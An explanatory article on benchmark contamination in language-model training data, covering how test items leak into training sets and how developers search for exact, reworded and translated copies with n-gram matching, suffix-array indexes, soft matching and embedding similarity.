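# Detecting benchmark contamination in training data by similarity search and LLM checks for rephrased samples

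## What is benchmark contamination, and who can search for it?

A benchmark is a standard test for language models. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks, each with a reference answer or automatic check, and a model's score is based on how many it gets right. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems, HumanEval has short programming tasks, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A benchmark item is one question or task together with its answer. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and researchers use them to choose between models.

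Benchmark contamination is the presence in a model's training data of benchmark items, or of texts equivalent to them. Decontamination is the removal of such texts before training. A benchmark score is supposed to show how the model would do on new questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show this if the model learned from the items themselves. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. A language model's developer can search the training data for contamination, but the people who read the score usually cannot see that data.

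### How test items reach the model

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it scraped from the web. Researchers also publish benchmarks on the web for others to use. Developers filter the text they scrape, but the filtering is imperfect. In *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) regard preventing contamination completely at this stage as impractical.

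Some benchmarks are built from public material. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified all come from reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must write a fix for each one. Many AI developers train their models on those same projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed grading and contamination as the two reasons the company stopped reporting scores on the test. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. The hidden tests for one task called for a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 still mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

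Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on smaller and more carefully chosen data. Cheng and colleagues think that companies rarely fine-tune on benchmark items directly, though academics do it on purpose in experiments. Still, there are recent signs that test material enters at this stage. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and told the model to list its instructions. It listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which the task doesn't mention. That case alone is weak evidence, because a model might guess ordinary choral ranges. But the same probe produced apparent hidden requirements on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the model's predecessor.

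A less obvious source of contamination is synthetic data, meaning training text written by another language model. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found reworded HumanEval tasks, apparently included by accident, in a training set generated by GPT-3.5. The risk has grown since then. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, point out that developers now often reword existing text deliberately and at scale, which would produce many reworded copies of any test item in the source text.

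Even a private benchmark can leak when it is used. Someone who runs it on a company's model has to send the company the questions, which may end up in later training data.

### What exposure does to a score

In the simplest case, a contaminated model recalls the answer. *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* (Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is 123 + 456?" A model that was trained on this question and its answer may reproduce 579 without doing the addition.

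Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) produced this effect under controlled conditions in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pretrained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to roughly zero. The models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics that carried over to the altered problems. Because these models were tiny by current standards, the number of copies that would produce the same effect in a large model may be quite different.

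Contamination can make a large difference to the scores of recent public models. Qin and colleagues tested four base models (models that have only been through pretraining) on 20 benchmarks and let each keep writing after it had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the next questions of the test set, in order, with their correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including the reference solutions. When the researchers gave no credit for any item that a model had reproduced, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four to last. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, since a model might well solve some leaked items unaided. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to under 4, which surely underestimates its programming ability.

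Finding an item in the training data does not show how much it raised the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures that effect separately, by experiment. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in, and made the correct value depend on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. He then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same items. Exposure raised accuracy in every comparison, by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points over a chance level of 25%. The gain varied with the model and the programming language, even though he repeated each fact 32 times in every case, so there is no fixed number of points to subtract for a contaminated item.

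### Four levels of access

The checks a person can run depend on what they have access to. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, distinguish four levels of access. Black-box access means seeing only the model's answers. Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model assigns to its output, and white-box access adds the weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Oracle access, a term they introduced, means access to all the training data.

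A search of the training data does not need the model, although the ranking suggests that each level includes the ones before it. In a comparison of methods, Yang and colleagues explain that string matching and embedding search (which compares texts by numerical summaries of their meaning) need only the data. A developer can therefore run both before the model exists.

The term "white-box" has more than one meaning. Cheng and colleagues apply it to methods that use either the model's internals or its training data, so they classify string matching and embedding search as white-box. Dekoninck's narrower term is more useful here because anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which gives white-box access in the ordinary sense, even while the developer keeps the training data secret.

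Grey-box methods use the probabilities a model gives to the words of a test item, since unusually high probabilities suggest that the text was in its training data. Black-box methods test the model's behavior, for instance by checking whether it can complete a partial question word for word.

Neither kind of evidence can show that a model is uncontaminated. Qin and colleagues note that when their probe found no leaked items, this did not prove that the training data contained none. Their probe could also flag items that had not leaked. All four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ by one word, probably because a model shown one sentence of a pair can write the other without having seen it.

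Oracle access avoids much of this guesswork, but few people have it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers on what they disclose, found that training data was among the subjects companies were most opaque about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to publish about their own searches for contamination.

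The exceptions are models whose makers have released the training data, such as Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later training data but, because of cost, only a 1% sample of its pretraining text. A public website, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists how much of each benchmark appears in several open collections of web text, and anyone can submit new benchmarks to it.

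All of this assumes that the developer wants to find contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues showed that a developer determined to hide it could evade the detection methods of the time.

### Searching before training and searching afterwards

A developer with oracle access can search at two points. The first is before training, when the developer removes any data that matches a benchmark item, which is called decontamination. If the search is good, the benchmark score needs no correction. This works only for benchmarks the developer already has.

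After training, it is too late to remove contaminated data, but the developer can still report a separate score for the clean subset, the benchmark items with no match in the training data. *HRM-Text* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports such a score. Its developers searched for runs of 13 and of 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared in both the training data and the test questions. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the larger version of the model scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions in the strictly clean subset. The developers took this as evidence that the model's ability did not come from having seen the test.

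The reasoning is sensible, but the clean subset may still contain contaminated questions that the search missed. A check for shared runs of tokens will miss a test question that appears in the training data in different words. The clean and contaminated groups may also differ in difficulty, as Singh observes, so a gap between their scores may not come from exposure, and the absence of a gap does not rule exposure out.

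A more basic objection is that exposure to some items can raise scores on others. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on close equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose about as much on the other half. If they had reported the untouched half as a clean subset, its score would have been inflated too. The effect was weaker or absent in some of their other experiments, but where it occurs, the score on a clean subset does not show how an uncontaminated model would perform.

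### One item or a whole benchmark

"Contaminated" can describe a single benchmark item or a whole benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues write D for the training data and D′ for the benchmark. An item x is contaminated if it is in D, and the benchmark is contaminated if D and D′ share at least one item (D ∩ D′ ≠ ∅).

The second condition is easy to meet. One leaked question out of a thousand is enough, although by itself it can change the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Knowing only that a benchmark is contaminated is therefore little help in judging the score. A search of the training data checks each item separately, so it can show which items are affected and what share of the benchmark they make up. Developers need to know which items are affected to report a clean subset. Some methods that rely on the model's behavior can only determine whether the benchmark as a whole is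 contaminated.

### From exact copies to shared solutions

In real data, whether a benchmark item x is in the training data D depends on how much a training text can differ from x and still count as a match. The formal definition treats "x is in D" as simply true or false.

An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a benchmark item word for word, apart from formatting. In one GSM8K problem, which begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", the solver must calculate what Janet earns by selling the eggs she does not use. A web page that reproduces the problem in full is an exact duplicate.

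A rephrased sample keeps the meaning of the original but uses different words, another human language or, for programming tasks, different code. The term comes from Yang and colleagues, whose detection tool uses a language model to compare texts. In their rephrased version of one math problem, Janet's ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest is also reworded but keeps the same numbers and answer.

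The widest class is the semantic duplicate, which includes rephrased samples. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a semantic duplicate if it shares the logical core of the test item, so that learning to solve the training problem is enough to solve the test item. Their example is an item from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. The reference solution works through the list with a loop. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, they found a function that flattens the list by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs look quite different, but someone who had learned either could pass the test. The definition also covers training texts that pose a more general problem than the test item.

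Angulo and colleagues call an exposure direct contamination if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. By this test, reworded and translated items are direct contamination, as verbatim copies are, but the list-flattening function is not, because programmers often write such functions without having heard of MBPP.

### Precision, recall and F1

A search for duplicates can make two kinds of mistake, false matches and missed duplicates, which researchers score separately. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates, where a pair is one benchmark item and one training text. Recall is the share of real duplicates that the search flags.

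Suppose that a test collection holds 1,000 pairs, of which 50 are real duplicates, and that a search flags 40 pairs, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%. Its recall is 30/50, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 is much lower than their ordinary average. A useless search that flagged all 1,000 pairs would have perfect recall and 5% precision, which average 0.53, but its F1 would be below 0.10.

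Whether false matches or missed matches matter more depends on the purpose of the search. Before training, a developer can usually spare the harmless text that a low-precision search removes, but low recall leaves test items in the training data. After training, when the search is used to select a clean subset of the benchmark, low recall leaves contaminated items in that subset and low precision removes uncontaminated ones.

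A method's precision depends on how rare duplicates are, so a published figure may not hold for other data. For example, a method that finds every duplicate and wrongly flags 1% of all other pairs would flag 101 pairs in a test collection of 100 duplicates and 100 other pairs, for a precision of 99%. With the same 100 duplicates among 100,000 other pairs, it would flag 1,100, for a precision of 9%. Real training data are far closer to the second case. Recall is even harder to measure in real training data because nobody has a complete list of the duplicates, so researchers often use collections in which they planted the duplicates themselves.

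## How do developers search for copied text?

The simplest way to find a benchmark item in training data is to look for the same words in the same order. OpenAI checked GPT-2's training data this way in 2019, and many developers still use some version of this method. They usually compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. An n-gram overlap is an n-gram that appears in both a training text and a benchmark item.

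### From text to n-grams

Copies of a question rarely match exactly. A website may change the capitalization, apostrophe style or line breaks, and an exact comparison would then miss the copy. Developers therefore normalize both texts before comparing them. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training set, describes a typical procedure: convert all characters to a standard form, lowercase the text, split it into words, and drop very common words such as "the". Some material needs its own treatment. For theorems in the proof language Lean, *daVinci-Prover* (2026) removes comments and proofs and replaces the theorem's name with a placeholder, so that a copy under another name still matches.

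Developers next slide a window of n words along each benchmark item. The GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks has 52 words, so it contains 52 − 13 + 1 = 40 different 13-grams. The first begins at "Janet's" and ends at "every", the second begins at "ducks" and ends at "morning", and so on.

A program then enters all the n-grams in an index, typically a hash table, which converts each n-gram to a number and stores the item's label under that number. Looking up an n-gram takes about the same time however large the table is. The program cuts the training data into n-grams in the same way and looks up each one. The MixtureVitae team excluded exam instructions and other boilerplate from its index, along with any n-grams that also occur in the benchmark's training split, the part published for training.

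One shared n-gram doesn't prove that a training text contains the item, so the developer also has to decide how much overlap is enough.

### How much overlap is enough?

The strictest rule flags a text for a single shared n-gram. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-3. Before training, the researchers searched for any 13 consecutive words that the training data shared with a test set, and removed each match along with a 200-character window around it. They had at first deleted the whole document, but this could remove an entire book because a test passage from Wikipedia quoted one line of it. They also ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, since most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate, but this exemption would also leave in a test question that had spread to more than ten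 documents.

A second search, run after training, revealed that a bug had made the filter fail on long documents. Retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so the team left out several benchmarks that overlapped almost completely with the training data. For the others, it compared the score on the full benchmark with the score on its clean subset. In this search, n ranged from 8 to 13 for ordinary language tasks, depending on the length of a benchmark's items. Below 8, too many matches were accidental. The upper limit of 13 was chosen to save computing time, but it has since become a convention. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks as training data, reports a search that flags a document for a single shared 13-gram, and calls the resulting counts upper bounds on the true leakage.

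GPT-3's results show why the number of flagged items is an upper bound on contamination. The search flagged 8,898 of the 9,536 items in DROP, whose questions each refer to a passage of text. But every matching document that the team found contained only the passage, which the test supplies anyway, and not the questions or answers. GPT-3 scored much worse on the few unflagged items (29.5, against 36.5 for the whole benchmark), but Brown and colleagues think this is more likely because those items were of a somewhat different kind than because of contamination.

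For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for matching strings of characters instead of words. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company removed all spaces and symbols from its exam questions and the training data, picked three random 50-character substrings of each question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in a training text. This needs only three lookups per question. But if a web page reproduces only half of a long question, the search will miss it about one time in eight, because all three substrings will fall at least partly outside the copied half. The report notes that small differences in wording can also hide a copy, and that the search can produce false matches because it used only the questions, not the answers.

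Other rules measure what share of an item appears in the training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, take every 50-character substring that starts at a new word and compute

η = (substrings that appear at least once in the corpus) / (all substrings of the item)

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. A high share is less likely to occur by chance than a single match. But the substrings can come from different documents, so an item made of stock phrases might score high even if nobody copied it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a remedy called Longest-Match, which counts only the longest continuous stretch of text that an item shares with the training data.

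Developers now often combine these ideas. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, describes a search that computes the share of a benchmark question's 8-grams and 13-grams found in each training prompt. If the share is high, a language model checks the question and prompt together to determine whether the prompt is contaminated.

### Choosing n

A larger n raises precision, because two unrelated texts rarely share a long run of words. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work in a computer terminal, gives this reason for choosing 13. A smaller n raises recall, because shorter runs are more likely to survive editing. In Janet's problem, changing four well-placed words (the 13th, 26th, 39th and 52nd) leaves no 13-gram intact, but it takes six changes to leave no 8-gram intact.

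Short items are also hard to search for. The complete MMLU question "What do you call three consecutive strikes in bowling?" has only nine words, so a 13-gram search can't find it unless the index includes the answer options. Short items are also more likely to match something by chance, so some developers require a minimum length. In daVinci-Prover's data, a match between two Lean statements counts automatically only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters.

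Rewording defeats all the usual values of n. Yang and colleagues reworded Janet's problem as follows (the original is on the left):

| Original | Rephrased |
|---|---|
| "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." | "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day." |
| "bakes muffins for her friends every day with four" | "uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily" |
| "She sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily" | "The remaining eggs are sold at the daily farmers' market" |

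The longest runs of words that the two full versions share are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", which are four words each. Rules based on 8, 10 or 13 words therefore miss the copy. The 50-character rule misses it too, because the longest shared stretch is 20 characters without spaces. A 4-gram rule would catch it, but would also flag any page containing "at the farmers' market". Yang and colleagues searched for their rephrased MMLU and HumanEval items with 10-grams and got an F1 score of zero on every set.

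The same searches also flag unrelated questions as matches. Yang and colleagues give the example of two abstract algebra questions from MMLU, each of which presents a pair of statements and asks which are true. One pair is about groups whose order is the square of a prime and about Sylow subgroups, and the other is about groups of order 42. Knowing the answer to one question doesn't give the answer to the other. But both end with the same four options in the same order: "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Counting the option letters, that makes a run of 12 identical words, which is enough to trigger an 8-gram or 10-gram rule but one word too short for a 13-gram rule.

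So an 8-gram or 10-gram search misses the copy of Janet's problem and flags two different algebra questions as a match. Changing n can't fix both errors at once. Developers can reduce the false matches by treating the parts of an item separately, as several recent tools do.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Training data for a large model can run to tens of trillions of tokens, while a benchmark seldom has more than a few thousand items, so it takes fewer computing resources to index the benchmarks and read through the training data once. GPT-2's developers saved memory with a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To look one up, the program checks whether all of that n-gram's bits are 1. A Bloom filter never misses an n-gram that it holds, but it sometimes reports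 one that it doesn't hold, because other n-grams have set the same bits. GPT-2's developers could therefore only put probabilistic bounds on the overlap. For GPT-3, OpenAI computed exact matches by spreading the work over many machines.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more elaborate tool called decon, from the Allen Institute for AI. It samples n-grams from a training document at regular intervals instead of looking up every one, because a copied question should be long enough to contain at least one sample. Most samples match nothing. When one matches a benchmark item, the program searches outward in both directions for more matches with that item, and stops tracking it after 11 misses. A copy with a few edited words can therefore still get a high score. The program does not start this search from n-grams so common that a match means little.

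The score for the overlap gives more weight to rare n-grams:

O = (total weight of the item's n-grams found in the document) / (total weight of all the item's n-grams)

Suppose an item has two common n-grams weighted 1 each and two rare ones weighted 4 each. A document with only the common pair scores 2/10, while one with only the rare pair scores 8/10, although each contains half of the n-grams.

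Decon scores the question, the answer and any passage separately and combines the scores. By default, the question counts for 75% and the answer for 25%. If there is a passage, the question counts for 70%, the answer for 20% and the passage for 10%. Decon adjusts these weights for short questions. A page that contains only the passage scores very low, which avoids the problem that GPT-3's developers had with DROP. Scoring the parts separately also helps with multiple-choice questions. An early version of Decon matched answers by their letters alone, and the Olmo team improved its precision by matching the full text of the answer instead.

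Separate scoring also helps detect copies that no longer look like the original. The Olmo team found many training texts that repeated the fields of a benchmark item word for word, with new wording from a template between them. In some datasets, entire validation or test splits had been copied this way.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) ran decon on all the training data for its open models, with 8-token n-grams instead of the default of 5, and removed every document that scored at least 0.85 against the benchmarks it reports. It lists 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or more, so these were nearly exact copies. At the default weights, a page with a complete question but no answer scores 0.75 and stays in the training data. *K2-Horizon* also states that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. *FLUX* (2026) reports that decon found only 243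 overlapping documents among about 62 million. Low counts like these are little help in estimating how much reworded test material is left.

A developer who indexes the benchmarks must read through all the training data again to check for each new benchmark. Indexing the training data instead takes far more computing resources at the start but lets the developer look up any new item within seconds.

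Most tools of this sort use a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. To find "ana", the program compares it with the suffix in the middle of the list, keeps the half that could contain a match, and repeats. The two suffixes that start with "ana" are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them without reading the rest of the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only one step, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

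*Hubble* (2025), which trained a set of models for studying memorization, planned to insert certain texts into the training data a controlled number of times, so it used the search engine infini-gram to find copies that were already there. For a text of more than 40 tokens, it searched for stretches half as long as the text, starting a new stretch at every quarter of the text's length, and removed training documents with large overlaps. Benchmark items are usually very short, and deleting every document that matched one could have removed too much training data, so the team instead chose not to insert any item that already appeared there word for word. They checked the matches by hand.

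According to Xu and colleagues, a standard suffix array and the text together need about six times as much storage as the text alone. Their system, infini-gram mini, uses an FM-index, a compressed structure that biologists have long used to search DNA. It keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and replaces the text with a string of the characters that come before each suffix, in the sorted order of the suffixes. For "banana" with an end marker $, this string is "annb$aa". Equal letters tend to end up together, which makes the string easy to compress, and the program can still recover any part of the original by working backwards through it.

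The index takes up 44% as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text in about 50 days on one large machine, and estimate that 75 such machines would have taken 19 hours. The smaller index makes searches slower, because the program has to reconstruct what it didn't store. The program can count the occurrences of a short string within 0.4 seconds, but counting those of a 1,000-character string can take 25 seconds.

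Xu and colleagues then searched this text for 24 benchmarks, taking up to 1,000 items from each. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, 27.7% of MMLU items were dirty, as were 32.6% of items in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The rate for GSM8K was only 0.2%, but it reached 5.5% in a web crawl from January 2025. The highest rate was 40.1%, for the reading benchmark SQuAD. Readers should treat this rate with the same caution as GPT-3's result for DROP, because for reading benchmarks the researchers searched for the passages, and SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia.

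They also had a language model sort the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark, and another 10.9% appeared without any answer. Only about 1% were false matches, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which turned up in an unrelated dialogue. A strict string search is therefore usually right when it flags an item, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that an item is clean. This search was even case-sensitive, so a change in capitalization could hide a copy.

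### Allowing for changed words

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) still uses a suffix array but matches similar words as well as identical ones. It represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar vectors. It then looks for passages whose words are close to those of the query, in the same order. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympic gold medallist" and "olympics silver medalist".

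To compare two phrases of equal length, the program first computes the cosine similarity cᵢ of each pair of words, which is 1 for identical words and lower for less similar ones. It combines them as

similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

If every word is the same, the sum is zero and the similarity is 1. Otherwise the worst-matching pair largely determines the result, and the other pairs lower it slightly. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word pairs have cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.85, and the combined score is 0.62. The program also multiplies the score by a factor below 1 for each inserted or deleted word. This factor is close to 1 for words that carry little information, such as "of".

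Searching for reworded text is difficult because a phrase can have so many variations. If each word in a ten-word query had ten acceptable substitutes, there would be ten billion phrases to look up. SoftMatcha 2 builds the phrases one word at a time and discards any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. In one test with a loose similarity threshold, a five-word query typically had about 75,000 acceptable variations, but only about 49 of them occurred in the corpus.

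A new layout for the suffix array needs only one disk read per exact lookup, which makes those lookups about 33 times faster than infini-gram's. On FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of the soft searches took less than 0.28 seconds. But the index takes up 21.6 terabytes for 6.7 terabytes of text.

Yoneda and colleagues used the program to search FineWeb-Edu for questions from seven benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and ARC-Challenge. They took up to 400 questions from each, 2,564 in total. They cut each question into 10-token pieces and flagged it if at least 80% of the pieces had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 questions (13.2%). The soft search flagged 36 more (1.4%). Of these, 23 came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, eight from MATH, four from ARC-Challenge and one from GSM8K.

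The researchers then inspected all 36 by hand:

| Verdict | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic contamination | 18 | A page repeats an MMLU question about direct and alternating current, without the word "in" |
| Template leakage | 11 | A page asks for the larger of two numbers with a given sum and difference, as a MATH item does, but with other numbers |
| False positive | 7 | A MATH item asks for x in 3x + 5 = 29, and a page asks for x in x + 7 = 19 |

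By their count, 29 of the 36 were real finds, a precision of 81%. But most of the 18 cases of "semantic contamination" are hardly reworded. The copy has an extra comma, a missing article or "we" instead of "you". An exact search that ignored punctuation, as GPT-3's did, would probably have caught several. A few of the others are doubtful. One MMLU question mentions the US law on Native American graves, followed by "problems often arise". The program matched it to a passage that discusses one particular skeleton, names the same law and continues with "The trouble is".

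The line between template leakage and a false positive is also not very firm. The researchers counted "What is 123 / 8?" as leaked because a page contains the same question for 163/4, but they did not count a question about the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55, although a page contains a worked solution for 30 and 56. The template cases may still matter more than the near-copies. In the example with the sum and difference, the solution directly follows the problem in the training text, and a model could learn the method from it.

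The precision of 81% applies only to the 36 additional items. The search's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many reworded items it missed. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that the program compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". The program also depends on word order. The rephrased version of Janet's problem turns "She sells the remainder" into "The remaining eggs are sold", and there are similar changes throughout the text. SoftMatcha 2 would very likely miss this version, because swapping similar words and adding or dropping a few others is not enough to turn the original into it.

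## How does embedding search find reworded text?

Embedding search represents a whole text with one vector, while SoftMatcha 2 uses one for each word, so embedding search depends much less on word order. The vector, called an embedding, is a list of numbers that a language model computes from everything in the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The two versions of Janet's problem describe the same ducks, eggs and prices, so their embeddings should be close together.

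### From a text to an embedding

Like other language models, an embedding model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. Its layers then adjust each vector according to the other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers in a text about rivers than in one about loans. The model must then produce a single vector for the whole text. *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024) describes how E5-mistral-7b-instruct, a leading model of the time, uses the last layer's vector for a special token that marks the end of the text. In models of this kind, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so only the final token's vector can reflect the whole text.

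*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a guide for developers, includes some models that turn each text into a vector of 768 numbers and one that produces 2,560. Longer vectors need more storage and memory.

Developers usually train embedding models on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that these pairs have closer embeddings than unrelated texts do. This makes the models good at finding relevant text, but a highly relevant text may not duplicate a benchmark item. For example, a good explanation of Sylow subgroups is relevant to every exam question about them, even if it contains none of those questions.

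### Cosine similarity

To compare two embeddings a and b, a program computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². For example, the three-number embeddings a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2) both have length √9 = 3. The top of the fraction is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. For a and c = (2, −2, 1), the top is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are at right angles.

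The measure ignores the vectors' length. The vector (2, 4, 4) points the same way as a but is twice as long, so their similarity is exactly 1. Developers often scale all embeddings to length 1 in advance, which leaves only the sum of products to compute. AI chips compute such sums very quickly.

### Searching a corpus

Each text gets one embedding regardless of its length, so a single test question in a long web page would hardly affect the page's embedding. Developers therefore cut the training data into chunks. Spiesberger and colleagues used chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens to search Olmo 3's data. They embedded MBPP tasks and solutions separately to search the pretraining data, but embedded each task together with its solution to search the fine-tuning sets, which consist of prompts with responses.

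The program then computes the similarity between every benchmark item and every chunk. Spiesberger and colleagues compared each item with about 350 million texts. The 468 problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site, therefore required about 164 billion comparisons.

A search can select pairs to check by top-k retrieval, which takes the k most similar chunks for each item, or by a threshold, which takes every chunk above a fixed similarity. Top-k retrieval returns k chunks even when none of them is a duplicate. For example, the murder mysteries in the reasoning benchmark MuSR had no match in Olmo 3's data above about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they checked by hand. A top-100 search would still have returned 100 texts for every mystery, while a threshold of 0.5 would have returned none. Top-k retrieval can also miss duplicates. If the data contain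 300 copies of an item, a top-100 search will leave at least 200 of them in place. Top-k retrieval therefore suits a developer who wants to know whether an item has any duplicate, because it limits the number of pairs to check. A developer who wants to delete every duplicate needs a threshold or a very large k.

Embeddings capture some similarity that string matching misses. Spiesberger and colleagues generated duplicates of benchmark items and tested several similarity measures on them. In most cases, the cosine similarity of embeddings separated duplicates from other pairs better than counts of shared words or shared two- and three-word sequences.

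### Why no single threshold works

A search misses duplicates if its similarity threshold is too high and flags unrelated texts if it is too low. Yang and colleagues showed that the right threshold differs even between subjects of the same benchmark. They measured how similar different questions were within each of several MMLU subjects. Unrelated abstract algebra questions were so similar that avoiding false matches would require a threshold of about 0.8. At that threshold, a search would miss many reworded sociology questions, but lowering it to 0.4 would produce many false matches in algebra.

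This is probably because algebra questions draw on a small stock of terms and set phrases. Logic puzzles have the same problem. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for items from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles such as working out who lives in which house, they found some real copies, but most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type.

Setting a separate similarity cutoff for each item avoids part of the difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues took the closest 0.1% of texts for each item, whatever their similarity, so an algebra question would get a higher cutoff than a sociology question. But 0.1% of 350 million texts is 350,000 per item, too many to check, so they examined only samples from this group or the closest matches.

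Each embedding model needs its own similarity threshold. To search for reworded HumanEval tasks, Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 for embeddings from CodeLlama, a code model, and at 0.6 for those from a small model trained on questions and answers. The two did about equally well on tasks reworded in Python, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94. A badly matched threshold can miss nearly all duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.8 with UniXcoder, another code model, on MBPP duplicates they had already confirmed, it caught 0.2% of them.

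The F1 scores above come from a test with 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random ones, but duplicates are far rarer in real training data. In a search of 350 million texts, a false-match rate of one in 100,000 would produce 3,500 false matches for every benchmark item.

### Translated items

Translation changes every word of an item. Training an embedding model mostly on English doesn't teach it to place a Chinese sentence near its English equivalent, but multilingual training does. *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (2024), a survey, describes multilingual models as representing different languages in a shared vector space.

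Yang and colleagues tested one model of each kind on MMLU questions that they had reworded in English or translated into Chinese, with a threshold of 0.5. The F1 scores were:

| Subject | English model, reworded | English model, translated | Multilingual model, reworded | Multilingual model, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Sociology | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
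| US history | 0.805 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.985 |

Judging by its scores on translations, the English model found roughly ten of the 100 translated algebra questions, one of the sociology questions and none of the history questions. The multilingual model found nearly all of them. Its one bad result is odd because it missed most of the history questions reworded in English but found their Chinese translations. Yang and colleagues say only that the model struggles with this subject.

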